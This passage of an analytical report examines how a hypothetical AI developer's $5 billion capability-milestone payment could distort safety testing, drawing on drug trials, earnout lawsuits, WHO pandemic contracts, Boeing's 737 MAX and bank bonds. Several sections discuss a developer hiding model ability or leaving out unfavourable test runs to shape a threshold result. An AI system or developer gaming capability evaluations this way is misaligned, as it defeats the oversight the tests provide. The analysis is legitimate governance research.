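For the ten largest companies, dropping weak drugs explained all but 3.4 points of the 21.9-percentage-point increase, and the remainder could have been chance. For smaller companies, 18.4 points of a 25.8-point increase remained unexplained. The smaller companies were also more likely to continue after a weak Phase 2 result. In Guedj and Scharfstein's cancer sample, young companies were less selective at an earlier stage, when deciding whether to start Phase 2.

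The calculation assumes that a drug would do about as well in Phase 3 as in a similar Phase 2 trial. Companies may have legitimate reasons for doing better in Phase 3, because they have learnt which dose to use and which patients benefit. But large companies learn too, and their results could be explained without this. Adda and colleagues suggest that small companies have more to gain from a good result and less reputation to lose. They didn't test the effect of milestone payments, and the register doesn't show which sponsors were due to receive one if a trial succeeded.

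The earlier calculation assumed that small shifts in a score take little effort, which would produce a cluster of reported scores at exactly 80. The trial register suggests that when a test is hard to adjust, missing results deserve more attention than those just over the threshold. A reviewer who examines Calder's 80 very closely could still miss four earlier runs that Calder never reported.

### Deadlines for the regulator

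Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which in return has aimed to decide on most applications within a fixed time. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that approvals bunched in the last two months before these deadlines, and that drugs approved then were more likely to leave the market later for safety reasons or to need a severe new warning. FDA staff disputed the data and the conclusion in a published reply. Carpenter's team corrected its data and stood by the finding, and a longer analysis in 2012 had a similar result.

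Regulators may rush reviews even without a formal deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li found in 2021 that drug approvals in several countries surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved at those times later had more reports of serious side effects, including deaths. The researchers believe that officials hurry to finish pending work. Reports of side effects are an imperfect measure, because they also depend on how many people take a drug and how readily doctors report problems. In both studies, hurried review is one possible explanation for the correlation. Applications that reach the deadline may be the more difficult ones, although that wouldn't easily explain a surge before holidays.

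Neither study tests milestone payments. The officials were under time pressure but had no money at stake. The findings are therefore relevant to Calder's outside testers, who may have no financial interest in the $5 billion but will know that the contract expires on 31 December, which could put them under similar pressure.

### Approval triggers and hazard triggers

Before a company receives $100 million for a drug's approval, the FDA must find that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The officials who make that finding get none of the money. A company that discovers a dangerous side effect stands to lose both the approval and the payment, so it has a reason to make the drug safer and a reason to hide the problem. This can be called an approval trigger, because the event that releases the money also lifts a restriction. Calder's 80 is a hazard trigger, because it releases the money when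 the model has become more dangerous and a restriction should begin.

The two kinds of trigger carry different risks. If a drug company exaggerates its results to win approval, patients may take a useless or harmful drug. If Calder exaggerates its results on a shared test, the investor is the main loser. The greater danger at Calder is that it truthfully scores 80 before the safeguards are ready, and an approval trigger carries no similar risk. The nearest equivalent in medicine would be paying a laboratory to create a more contagious virus, with the money due on the day it succeeded, whether or not the building was secure.

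However, many drug milestones are not tied to approval. A regulator must allow the first trials in people, but the decision to start Phase 2 is largely the company's own, and a payment for starting it does not require an outside finding that the drug works. Guedj and Scharfstein, Da Rin and colleagues, and AstraZeneca's reviewers all found the problem at this point. Calder's milestone is closer to the start of Phase 2 than to approval in who decides whether it has been met, so the research on weak drugs is a fair guide to how a developer might behave when it judges its own progress.

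Drug development is a poorer guide to the harm that follows. The drugs in these studies moved forward although they were too weak. Investors lost money and volunteers took part in trials with little hope of success, but most of those drugs still had to pass Phase 3 and regulatory review before reaching the public. An AI milestone, by contrast, is a concern when the model turns out to be strong. None of the AI laws described earlier requires a regulator to approve a general-purpose model before it goes on sale, and a model can do damage inside the company before anyone tries to sell it.

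Drug trials also follow fixed protocols. Before the first patient enrols, the sponsor writes down the dose, the number of patients and the main outcome, and it usually has to register the trial publicly. This may be why Adda and colleagues found no cluster of results just past the significance threshold. AI developers have no such common procedure, and a change of software moved GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 30 points without breaking any rule. To get an equally large change, a drug company would have to run a new trial, which could take years, and the old result would normally stay on the register. The drug studies therefore probably understate how much a milestone payment could distort the results of an AI test.

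## Disputes over whether a milestone was met

In most drug takeovers, as in most licences, the company that runs the trials also owes the milestone payments. The law firm Sidley explains that sellers therefore ask for an efforts clause, usually a promise that the buyer will use "commercially reasonable efforts" to develop the drug. If the buyer misses a deadline and the sellers sue, a judge has to decide what that phrase required.

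Troutman Pepper's *Chancery Addresses “Commercially Reasonable Efforts” Clauses* (2024) explains that an outward-facing clause holds the buyer to what similar companies would do, while an inward-facing clause holds it to how it treats its own products. Suppose similar companies would spend $50 million a year on a drug, but this buyer usually spends $20 million on one of its own. The buyer would have to spend about $50 million a year under the outward-facing clause and about $20 million under the inward-facing one.

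### Celgene's five weeks

Bristol-Myers Squibb bought the drug company Celgene in 2019. For each share, Celgene's owners received $50, one Bristol-Myers share and one contingent value right. Each right would pay $9, for a total of more than $6 billion, if the FDA approved three of Celgene's drugs by set deadlines. If Bristol-Myers missed any deadline, it would owe nothing on the rights. These terms appear in the Second Circuit's *UMB Bank v. Bristol-Myers* (2026), the latest appeal ruling in the dispute.

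Bristol-Myers met the first deadline. The FDA had not approved liso-cel, a lymphoma treatment, by the second, 31 December 2020. The agency had found problems at two sites where Bristol-Myers planned to make the drug, according to BioPharma Dive. It approved liso-cel on 5 February 2021, five weeks late, as Stempel (2024) reported in *Bristol Myers Faces Renewed, $6.7B Lawsuit Over Delayed Cancer Drug*.

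UMB Bank, the trustee for the holders, sued in June 2021, claiming that Bristol-Myers broke a promise to use "Diligent Efforts", partly by leaving necessary information out of its first application. No court has ruled on that claim, because the two sides have spent years arguing over whether UMB could sue. Judge Jesse Furman dismissed the case in September 2024, finding that investors had not followed the contract's procedure for replacing the trustee. UMB filed a second suit that November for $6.7 billion, and Furman let it go ahead in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers to Face $6.7 Billion Celgene Deal Payout Suit* (2025). On 13 August 2026 the appeals court set aside the 2024 dismissal, so both suits are now open.

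Because Bristol-Myers missed the deadline, it owed none of the all-or-nothing payment. The saving doesn't prove that the company delayed on purpose, since it also lost five weeks of sales and the FDA controlled the final date.

### Alexion's change of mind

Alexion bought Syntimmune in November 2018 to get an antibody for treating autoimmune diseases. It paid $400 million upfront and promised up to $800 million more in eight milestone payments, the first being $130 million for a successful Phase 1 trial. For seven years, it had to use commercially reasonable efforts to reach the milestones, judged by what a similar company would do. *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (Zurn, 2024) describes the dispute that followed.

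In early 2020 Alexion found that most of its supply of the drug was contaminated. The pandemic then halted its British trials, and Alexion paused a planned American trial because it judged that going ahead would be unsafe. In April it moved much of the programme's money to other drugs, so it was not ready to restart when supplies returned in September.

AstraZeneca bought Alexion in July 2021 and promised $500 million in recurring savings, which Alexion had to find. Within three weeks Alexion paused a Phase 2 trial in which the first patient was due to be treated the following week. In September it received early data from a trial in healthy volunteers. The results were typical of this kind of drug, but Alexion began to describe them as new and unexpected.

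A safety committee still allowed the volunteer trial to resume. Less than a week later, a primate's death in another study raised the possibility that the drug was unsafe in people, and Alexion paused the trial again. Two experts, one of them from AstraZeneca, saw no safety concern in the volunteer data, and the primate's death turned out not to indicate a risk to people. Alexion nevertheless ended the programme in December, giving the volunteer data as its main reason.

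Vice Chancellor Zurn ruled in September 2024 that the volunteer trial had met the first milestone, so Alexion owed the $130 million. She also ruled that Alexion had broken its efforts promise by ending the programme. She did not base that ruling on the pause during the pandemic. In June 2025 the court set damages for the breach at more than $180 million, according to Goodwin's *Delaware Court Awards More Than $180 Million* (2025). This is apparently the latest ruling in the case.

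### How Cephalon won under a similar clause

Cephalon bought Ception Therapeutics for $250 million upfront. It promised up to $200 million more for each of two diseases, a form of asthma and an inflammation of the esophagus, if American and European regulators approved Ception's drug to treat them. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Jeff Himawan v. Cephalon, Inc* (2024), Cephalon told the FDA in November 2012 that it was stopping work on the esophageal disease. Cephalon's new owner, Teva, agreed that the drug had failed against that disease and won approval for asthma instead.

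Ception's former owners sued over the milestone for treating a gullet disease and lost. The contract gave Cephalon "complete discretion" over the business as long as it did not avoid the payments in a commercially unreasonable way. The judge asked whether a reasonable company facing the same limitations and risks would have gone ahead out of self-interest (Gibson Dunn, *Delaware Court of Chancery Opines on Meaning of Commercially Reasonable Efforts*, 2024). The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision in *Jeff Himawan v. Cephalon, Inc* (Traynor, 2025), so it is final.

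Alexion's clause was also outward-facing, and its contract gave the buyer discretion over business decisions, as *Earnouts* (2024), a post on the DealLawyers.com Blog, points out. The judges differed over how closely the hypothetical comparison company should resemble the buyer. In the Cephalon case, that company shared the buyer's limitations and risks. Alexion's clause, in Goodwin's reading, left no room for the buyer to give the drug a lower priority. The facts also differed: Alexion's data looked normal, while Teva believed it had a failed treatment. The wording clearly mattered, but it is hard to say whether Alexion would have won under Cephalon's contract.

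### Johnson & Johnson's rival robots

Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, in April 2019. It paid $3.4 billion upfront and promised up to $2.35 billion more for ten milestones, but it paid none of that additional money. The largest payment for a regulatory milestone was $400 million, due if the FDA cleared Auris's iPlatform robot for two kinds of abdominal surgery by the end of 2021. Five other milestones that iPlatform could meet, worth $750 million together, were due by the end of 2023.

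The efforts clause was inward-facing, meaning that J&J had to treat the robots as it usually treated its own "priority medical device products". It could take ten factors into account, the first of which was "issues of efficacy and safety". It could not set out to avoid the payments or count their cost when making decisions.

Within days of the takeover, J&J set up a contest between iPlatform and Verb, a robot it was already developing. More than 80 Auris employees left their planned work to prepare for it. iPlatform won, but J&J then merged the two projects even though it expected a year's delay. J&J's chief executive asked why the combined robot was worth less than the two separate ones. The chief financial officer replied that the value improved "when you consider what will also happen with [the] contingent payment". In 2020 J&J reduced the value of the milestones in its accounts to zero,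 which gave it a gain of about $984 million.

The trial judge compared all this with J&J's treatment of Velys, its own orthopaedic robot, which had gone through nothing similar. J&J argued that the ten factors let it weigh profit and competition against the milestones. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (LeGrow, 2026). It held that J&J could choose among reasonable routes to a milestone, but could not do anything that would predictably prevent it from reaching that milestone.

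The trial judge had calculated the damages from the chances of success that the parties expected at the time of the merger:

| Milestones | Value | Expected chance | Damages | After the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First iPlatform clearance | $400 million | 75% | $300 million | Nothing |
| Five later clearances | $750 million | 80% | $600 million | $600 million |

J&J did not have to pay the first $300 million because the contract tied the milestone to "510(k)" clearance, a simpler FDA procedure, and the FDA later required a different one, De Novo, for the robot's first clearance. J&J's staff expected the change to add only about sixty days, well within the schedule's five-month buffer. The trial judge treated De Novo clearance as equivalent under the implied covenant of good faith, a rule that lets courts fill gaps in a contract. The Supreme Court reversed this on 12 January 2026, because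 judges may fill a gap only for events the parties could not have anticipated, and the FDA had warned Auris before the signing that 510(k) clearance might be unavailable.

The court entered final judgment on 26 January. Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented Auris's former shareholders, gives the amount as about $811 million, which presumably includes interest.

Part of that sum was for fraud. J&J's chief executive had told Auris that a $100 million milestone for treating lung tissue was almost certain. By then, J&J knew that a patient had died in a study of the catheter the treatment required and that the FDA was investigating. Auris learned of the death only after the merger.

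J&J's clearest success also concerned this milestone. Auris's former shareholders argued that J&J should have started a new study promptly after the death. J&J instead negotiated with the FDA, hoping to avoid more trials, but the FDA insisted on them and J&J missed the deadline. The trial judge found these efforts flawed in hindsight but commercially reasonable, because J&J was still trying to reach the milestone.

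Sellers have won some large awards, but buyers have won other recent cases. In March 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that the drug company Astellas did not owe $115 million in milestone payments, according to Pierson Ferdinand's *Court Of Chancery Rules Astellas Not Obligated To Pay $115 Million* (2026). In May another judge dismissed most of a similar claim against the device maker Zimmer Biomet, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Largely Dismisses Post-Merger Earnout Claims* (2026).

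### A six-week safety delay at Calder

Unlike these buyers, Calder is owed the money. An efforts clause in its contract would therefore bind Calder and protect the investor, who wants a fair chance to buy into a company with a strong model.

Suppose Calder has promised commercially reasonable efforts to score 80 by 31 December, when the $5 billion tranche expires. Its safety framework requires it to pause training if a model gets close to 80 before the safeguards are ready. On 10 December its safety staff conclude that this has happened, and Calder pauses training for six weeks to finish the safeguards. The model scores 80 on 4 February, five weeks after the deadline. Without the pause it would have done so on 24 December.

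Calder loses its right to the $5 billion under either kind of clause, because the payment is conditional on scoring 80 on time. An efforts clause determines only whether Calder has also broken its contract. Auris's former shareholders lost the lung milestone payment in this way. The judge found the delay reasonable, so J&J owed them nothing for missing the deadline, although it did owe damages for the fraud.

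Whether Calder has also committed a breach depends on the comparison the judge makes:

| Type of clause | Question for the judge | Helps Calder | Hurts Calder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outward-facing | Would a similar developer have paused? | Rivals paused after similar findings | Rivals kept training after similar findings |
| Inward-facing | Is this how Calder treats its other important models? | It paused earlier models at the same level | It let earlier models through |
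| Discretion, as in Cephalon's contract | Could a reasonable company with Calder's risks have paused? | Its staff recorded a specific danger | It had no serious reason to stop |

Under an outward-facing clause, Calder could point to OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 and to Anthropic's six-week delay in training. The investor would answer that other developers carried on. A judge might not find a close match for Calder. In Alexion's case, the judge found no comparable real company and used a hypothetical one, according to *Earnouts* (2024), an earlier post on the same blog. Calder would probably win if its pause was like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the clause protects it only up to the industry's normal level of caution, so a developer that is much more careful than its rivals runs the greatest risk of a breach.

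The question in Cephalon's case, what a company would do out of self-interest, has another weakness. A judge who considered only Calder's interests would, like Calder's investor, leave out most of the harm a stolen model could do to others.

An inward-facing clause, which judges a company against its own past practice, suits a developer that has consistently paused at the threshold. If Calder paused its last two models for five weeks each at the same threshold, another pause is its usual practice. If it ignored the threshold both times, its first serious pause will look like a departure from that practice, and the investor will ask what changed. The clause therefore gives a careless developer a perverse incentive to keep ignoring the threshold.

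On these facts, either clause would probably permit the six-week delay, because Calder's framework required the pause and training resumed when the safeguards were ready. The answer would change if Calder had spent those weeks moving its engineers to a more profitable product and called it a safety pause, since that would resemble J&J's merger of the two robots. This is an inference from cases about drugs and medical devices, and no court appears to have ruled on a safety pause by an AI developer.

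Calder's defence would be stronger if SB 53 obliged it to follow its framework, because a judge would then be unlikely to call the pause unreasonable. This argument wouldn't apply to a pause that the framework permits but doesn't require.

A judge would probably not move the deadline to help Calder. In *Delaware Supreme Court’s Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract*, Holmes, Halper and colleagues (2026) conclude from the Auris appeal that courts will not add terms for foreseeable events the parties left out. Calder could hardly claim that a safety pause was unforeseeable, because it published a document describing when it would pause. By the same reasoning, if Calder's contract names one version of a test and the publisher withdraws it in November, an excellent score on the replacement may earn nothing.

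If Calder did break its promise, the investor could claim the profit it lost. If the $5 billion would have bought shares that are now worth $6 billion, the claim would be for about $1 billion. But an investor free to waive the deadline could buy the shares in February, so it is more likely to use the missed date to demand a lower price than to sue. Calder would be in a weak position to refuse, particularly if it had already spent money it expected to receive in December.

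Calder should also be careful about what it tells the investor before signing. If its chief executive calls the December date almost certain while its safety staff already expect a pause, the investor could accuse Calder of the kind of fraud the court found at J&J.

### When the payer cites safety

If Calder's new owner owed the former shareholders $2 billion for a score of 80 by 31 December, the same six-week pause would save the owner the whole sum. An investor that supplies Calder's chips could get a similar result by withholding them and saying it was worried about misuse.

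Two of the buyers described above gave safety as a reason. Alexion cited its volunteer data, and J&J argued that the contest between its robots was partly an investigation of "efficacy and safety". Both lost. Their conduct suggests some things to check when a payer says that it stopped for safety's sake:

- Did the safety staff ask for the pause, or did the finance department get there first? Alexion's doubts about its drug grew after AstraZeneca had promised savings.
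- Did work restart once the reviewers were satisfied? Alexion ended its programme after its safety committee and two experts had found no reason to stop.
- Does the company pause its own products for the same reason? J&J did not put Velys through a contest.
- Had anyone counted the saved payment as a benefit? J&J's chief financial officer had, in writing.

Outsiders can rarely answer these questions before a lawsuit. The Auris case involved more than 1.5 million documents, 78 days of depositions and a ten-day trial, and the final judgment came more than five years after the shareholders sued. A developer short of cash could fail long before then. An AI developer would also have to show the other side its evidence about a dangerous ability, and it may have good reason to keep that evidence secret.

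Judges could also become too suspicious. Alexion's experts could say fairly clearly that the volunteer data showed no safety concern, but AI developers often have to act on much less evidence. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 because it could not rule out a critical ability in Astra. If a judge had required proof that the danger was real, that pause might have looked like a pretext. A buyer that expects this treatment has a reason to keep training when it is unsure whether a model is dangerous, even if it never meant to avoid the payment.

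## Cases where a payment and a safety rule had the same trigger

Most of the regulatory milestones in those lawsuits depended on approval, so reaching one lifted a restriction. Flu vaccines, airliners and bank bonds are closer to Calder's case, because the same event triggered both a financial term and a safety rule. Company profits are a looser parallel, because the second effect is a tax bill rather than a safety rule.

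### Vaccine contracts and the pandemic alert

In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) graded the threat from a new flu virus in phases from 1 to 6. It moved to phase 6, a pandemic, when the virus was spreading in at least two of its world regions, regardless of how many people were dying. Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, made the decision with advice from an Emergency Committee of 16 experts. WHO kept most of their names secret.

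*The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn 2010), a report for the Council of Europe, says that several European governments had signed "sleeping contracts" with vaccine manufacturers that took effect when WHO declared a pandemic. Britain had signed two in July 2007, with GlaxoSmithKline and Baxter. *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine 2010), the official review of Britain's response, explains that they gave the country a share of each company's production once WHO declared phase 6. Ministers could then order between 30 million and 132 million doses, and the larger number was enough to vaccinate everybody twice. Neither contract at first had a break clause, which would have let the government cancel later deliveries it didn't need. Baxter agreed to one in 2009, after the outbreak had begun, but GlaxoSmithKline did not.

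The same alerts also triggered public-health measures. Britain planned to send every household a leaflet at phase 4 and expected to convene its crisis committee then. Flynn quotes Klaus Stöhr, who ran WHO's pandemic planning until 2007, as saying that phase 6 meant governments should "kick in their plans whether they thought it was urgent or not". Officials could still act sooner, and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat recorded that Britain's committee met on 26 April 2009, a day before WHO moved to phase 4, because the news from Mexico was worrying enough.

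Chan declared phase 6 on 11 June 2009, when 74 countries and territories had confirmed cases. British ministers then confirmed an earlier decision to buy enough vaccine for the whole population. The government ordered 90 million doses from GlaxoSmithKline. Trials in October 2009 showed that people needed only one dose instead of two. By March 2010 the virus had killed 457 people in Britain, far fewer than planners had feared. In April 2010 GlaxoSmithKline agreed that Britain had to take only about 35 million doses.

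*WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), a joint investigation by the BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, found that experts who wrote WHO's 2004 guidance on flu drugs and vaccines had also received money from the companies that made them. WHO had not published these interests. Arnold Monto, a member of the Emergency Committee, had received $3,000 in speaker's fees from GlaxoSmithKline during 2009. Because the pandemic declaration "triggered the contracts", Cohen and Carter asked whether the manufacturers, which had invested about $4 billion in the vaccine, had supporters on the committee who pressed for the declaration. An accompanying editorial, *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu* (Godlee, 2010), cited a JP Morgan estimate that companies had made $7–10 billion from the vaccines.

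The claim about the contracts was too broad. Butler, in *Flu experts rebut conflict claims*, called it false because many countries had placed large orders weeks earlier. On 22 May, for example, the United States ordered $649 million of vaccine antigen and $283 million of adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. When Butler put this timeline to the BMJ's writers, they conceded the point.

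But Butler's list of early buyers includes Britain, where the trigger does seem to have mattered. Britain is probably on the list because its government announced agreements for up to 90 million doses on 15 May. Hine found that officials were still negotiating that early purchase when Chan made her declaration, so they never completed it, and the declaration released orders under the phase 6 contracts instead. The United States had ordered without waiting for the declaration.

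Critics also suspected that WHO had lowered the threshold. Until May 2009 its website described a pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", and the new description allowed for a mild one. Flynn thought the timing highly inappropriate even if WHO had no improper motive. WHO said that it had changed only the description, not the basic definition, and had settled the revisions in February, before anyone knew of the virus. A company that revises a safety threshold shortly before a payment will face the same suspicion, and can answer it better with dated drafts.

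Chan wrote that "at no time, not for one second, did commercial interests enter my decision-making," in a letter quoted in Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO's Chan responds to allegations of misconduct on flu pandemic* (2010). In *WHO Director-General replies to the BMJ* (2010), WHO agreed that hard questions were legitimate. CIDRAP News' *WHO defends pandemic actions, says rules need tightening* (2010) reports that WHO also regretted leaving its advisers' industry ties out of the 2004 guidance. Chan's conduct in the spring supports her denial to some extent, because an official working for the manufacturers would have had little reason to delay phase 6. In late May she was publicly defending her decision to hold off, according to KFF's *U.S. Releases $1B For H1N1 Vaccine Testing, Production*.

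In a resolution of 24 June 2010, *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly said it was alarmed by how the authorities had handled the outbreak. Flynn's draft had called on health authorities to publish all experts' interests and keep anyone with a conflict of interest out of sensitive decisions. WHO released the names of the committee's members that August, when it declared the pandemic over.

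In May 2011, an independent review panel commissioned by WHO and led by Harvey Fineberg of the US Institute of Medicine reported that it had found no evidence of malfeasance, and that no critic had produced direct evidence of commercial influence on WHO's decisions. It criticised the secrecy about the Emergency Committee, the needless complexity of the phases and the lack of a good measure of severity. Cohen and Carter had already questioned the panel's independence, because 13 of its 29 members came from the roster of experts that supplied the Emergency Committee, and one of them chaired that committee.

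On this evidence, the contracts probably did not bring the declaration forward, but they made this much harder for WHO to show. Barbara Mintzes, a drug-policy researcher, told Cohen and Carter that having a trigger point for vaccine contracts opened the system to exploitation. The defence of these contracts is that the money bought the safeguard. Britain paid for vaccine at the point in its plans when people might need it, and Hine accepted the comparison with insurance against a severe virus. An equivalent contract for Calder would pay a security firm when a model scored 80, but Calder's investor pays for the dangerous ability itself, and the money need not go towards protection.

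The phases were still a poor trigger for either purpose, because a virus can spread widely without being very dangerous. Hine's review recommended contracts with more flexible quantities. CIDRAP News' *UK pandemic review cites lessons learned for future planning* notes that the review also suggested flexible, evidence-based triggers for containing outbreaks, instead of reliance on alert levels.

### Boeing's promise to Southwest

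In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first American customer for its new 737 MAX. Boeing would take at least $1 million off the price of every MAX it delivered if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required simulator training for pilots who already flew the previous model. AirInsight quotes the term from the 2020 report of the House Transportation Committee, and CBS News puts the total discount at up to $400 million.

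The trigger was the FAA's decision on training. The agency needed to know how much the MAX differed from its predecessor, and Boeing, which had designed both, supplied most of that information. The FAA also let Boeing's employees do some certification work on its behalf. Critics thought this arrangement created a conflict of interest, according to Good Morning America.

The payment conflicted with the safety rule because Boeing would lose money if the FAA required pilots to practise handling the new aircraft's failures in a simulator. The clause also had an ordinary commercial purpose. Simulator sessions are expensive and take pilots off their routes, and Southwest flew only 737s. An airline choosing an aircraft years before the regulator has assessed it might reasonably want a guarantee about training costs, which Boeing could influence through the design.

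The important difference was software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. In 2016 Boeing redesigned it to act more forcefully. Hours after the redesign was approved, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the flight crew's manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA then accepted "Level B" training, which pilots could complete on a computer. In October 2018 and March 2019 two MAXs crashed after a failed sensor set off MCAS, and 346 people died.

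Investigators for the House Transportation Committee concluded that Boeing had avoided presenting MCAS as a new function because that would have invited more scrutiny and possibly simulator training. The committee's *Final Committee Report* quotes a 2017 email in which Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX rejected any simulator requirement, writing that "Boeing will not allow that to happen". The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). Those disputes concerned the design of Boeing's aircraft rather than pilot training, but they are relevant to the FAA's independence.

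In response to the report, Boeing said it had cooperated fully with the inquiry and was strengthening its safety culture. It had already changed its position on training in January 2020, when it recommended simulator sessions for all MAX pilots. The FAA required them that November. In January 2021, Boeing admitted in a $2.5 billion agreement with American prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of them, Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. At a hearing in December 2019, FAA administrator Stephen Dickson denied that the certification system was broken but agreed that it could improve.

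The Southwest clause's contribution is uncertain. The House Transportation Committee's majority staff, who worked for its Democratic leaders, wrote the report, though the contract term itself is not in doubt. Boeing was also competing with a new Airbus and promoted cheap training to every airline, so its managers would have wanted to avoid simulators even if Southwest had never asked for a discount. But the clause let Boeing's employees calculate what a simulator requirement would cost the company, when nobody could calculate in advance the harm from omitting the training.

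AI developers may make similar promises to customers, and a reviewer who looks only at investment contracts will miss them. Suppose Calder promises 200 companies a $2 million discount each if its safety framework restricts the new model. The discounts would add $400 million to the $1.5 billion cost of safeguards. With separate tests, Calder would then gain by hiding up to 4.4 points of ability instead of 3.9.

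### Bank bonds that disappear in a crisis

Banks sell bonds, called contingent convertible or additional tier 1 (AT1) bonds, that absorb losses when the bank is in trouble. The usual trigger is the bank's capital ratio, which is its shareholders' capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. If the ratio falls below a set level, often 7% or 5.125%, the bonds turn into shares or the bank writes them off and owes the holders nothing.

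Supervisors act on the same capital ratio. Under the international Basel III rules, a bank with no extra capital requirements must limit its dividends and bonuses once its ratio falls below 7%, and must keep all its profits at or below 5.125%. The payment and the safety rule therefore depend on the same measurement, and sometimes on the same number. The bank calculates the ratio itself, but auditors and supervisors can check it.

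The direction of the financial incentive depends on the type of bond. If a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, $7.2 billion of capital and $2 billion of bonds with a 7% trigger, a loss of $0.3 billion lowers its capital ratio to 6.9%, below the trigger.

- If the bank writes the bonds off, its capital rises to $8.9 billion. On paper, the shareholders are $1.7 billion better off than before the loss.
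- If the bonds convert into half the bank's shares, the old shareholders keep half of $8.9 billion, or $4.45 billion. They are $2.75 billion worse off than before the loss.

Shareholders could therefore welcome a write-off but would oppose a conversion. Managers will usually want to avoid both, since either would frighten depositors and limit bonuses, and they may be able to do so without raising new capital. If the bank reclassifies its loans as slightly safer and cuts its risk-weighted assets by 2%, its ratio rises from 6.9% to just over 7%, even though its borrowers are no more likely to repay.

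Researchers have found signs that banks do bias these estimates in their own favour. Plosser and Santos compared the risk that different American banks assigned to the same shared loans, and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng found that banks underreported the risk of their trading more when their capital had fallen. Mariathasan and Merrouche found that banks in richer countries reported lower risk once regulators let them use their own models, especially if the banks were weakly capitalised. The comparison of shared loans is the most convincing, because differences between borrowers can't explain why the banks reported different risks. None of the three studies isolates the effect of the bonds, since a bank short of capital has other reasons to report a better ratio.

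In the best-known write-off, at Credit Suisse, the ratio never reached its trigger. The bank reported a ratio of 14.1% at the end of 2022, about twice the highest trigger on its AT1 bonds, while customers were withdrawing their money. On 19 March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take it over with state support. The bonds had a second trigger, a "viability event", which covered certain kinds of state rescue. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, ordered the bank to write off all its AT1 bonds, relying partly on this trigger and partly on an emergency ordinance the government had just issued. Shareholders, who normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything, received UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs.

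The bondholders lost 16.5 billion Swiss francs ($20.5 billion). Some 3,000 investors challenged the order, according to Insurance Journal's *Credit Suisse Bondholders Given Fresh Hope by Swiss Court Ruling* (2025). They won the first test case on 1 October 2025, more than two and a half years after the write-off. The Federal Administrative Court ruled that the order had lacked a legal basis and revoked it (*Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments*, 2025). The judges found that the contractual event had not occurred, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements in March 2023, and that the relevant article of the ordinance was unconstitutional (summarised in JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful*, 2025).

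The court did not decide whether the bondholders should get their money back. FINMA (2025) announced an appeal to the Federal Supreme Court and defended the write-off as part of a package to stabilise the bank. The Federal Administrative Court's *Suspension of AT1 cases* (2025) records that about 360 proceedings depended on the outcome and that the court suspended the rest until the appeal ruling.

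The capital ratio was precise but measured the wrong thing, since a bank can have enough capital on paper and still run out of cash in a weekend. The viability event let FINMA act in time but led to a long dispute over whether it had happened. Although FINMA's officials had no financial stake in the bonds, they still had a reason to find that the event had happened, because the rescue they were trying to complete was easier with 16.5 billion francs less debt.

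Calder's investor might similarly add an alternative to the score of 80, such as a decision by the board that the model is "equivalent" to one that scores 80. This would help if the test became outdated. But the parties could end up in court over whether the model was equivalent, and the board would probably be deciding when it badly needed the money.

### One profit figure for investors and tax

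A large company usually calculates its profit twice, once for investors under accounting standards and once for the tax authority under tax law. The company controls both calculations, within the rules and subject to audits. Reporting a higher profit to investors can raise its share price, while a higher taxable profit raises its tax bill.

The profit a company reports to investors can differ from its taxable profit for honest reasons. If a company buys a $10 million machine that will last ten years, it may subtract $1 million a year from the profit it reports to investors, while tax law lets it deduct the whole cost at once. But the gap can also widen because managers overstate profit to investors or understate it to the tax authorities. *Book-Tax Conformity for Corporate Income* (Hanlon and Shevlin, 2005) describes how profits reported to American investors increasingly exceeded taxable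 profits in the late 1990s. Nobody was certain why, though many suspected inflated accounts, tax shelters or both.

One proposed remedy is to require companies to report the same profit figure to investors and the tax authority. A company that exaggerated its profit would then pay more tax, and one that understated it would look worse to investors. Blaylock, Gaertner and Shevlin set out this argument in *The association between book-tax conformity and earnings management* (2015) before testing it. The case for using a single test for Calder's payment and safeguards is based on the same reasoning.

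The costs need not be equal, however. Suppose a listed company invents $100 million of profit under a single-figure system with a 21% tax rate, and so pays an extra $21 million in tax. If investors believe the remaining $79 million will recur every year and value it at 15 times, the company's shares gain almost $1.2 billion in value, so the tax hardly discourages the exaggeration. A family company that never sells shares has no such gain and would still prefer to report less profit.

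Studies that compare countries disagree about whether using a single profit figure for both financial accounts and tax makes reporting more honest. *Does Book-Tax Conformity Deter Opportunistic Book and Tax Reporting* (Tang, 2015) covered 16,739 companies in 32 countries from 1994 to 2007 and found less manipulation of profits and less tax avoidance where book and taxable profits had to be closer. Blaylock and colleagues found more manipulation of profits where the two figures were closer.

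Part of the disagreement may come from differences in measurement. Tang built a new measure of how closely the law ties the two figures together. Blaylock and colleagues looked at the absolute size of the manipulation, which counts understated profits as well as exaggerated ones. Using a single figure could reduce exaggeration and still increase total manipulation if more companies began to understate their profits. Countries that tie the figures together also differ in how they enforce the law and who owns their companies, and it is hard to adjust for all of these differences.

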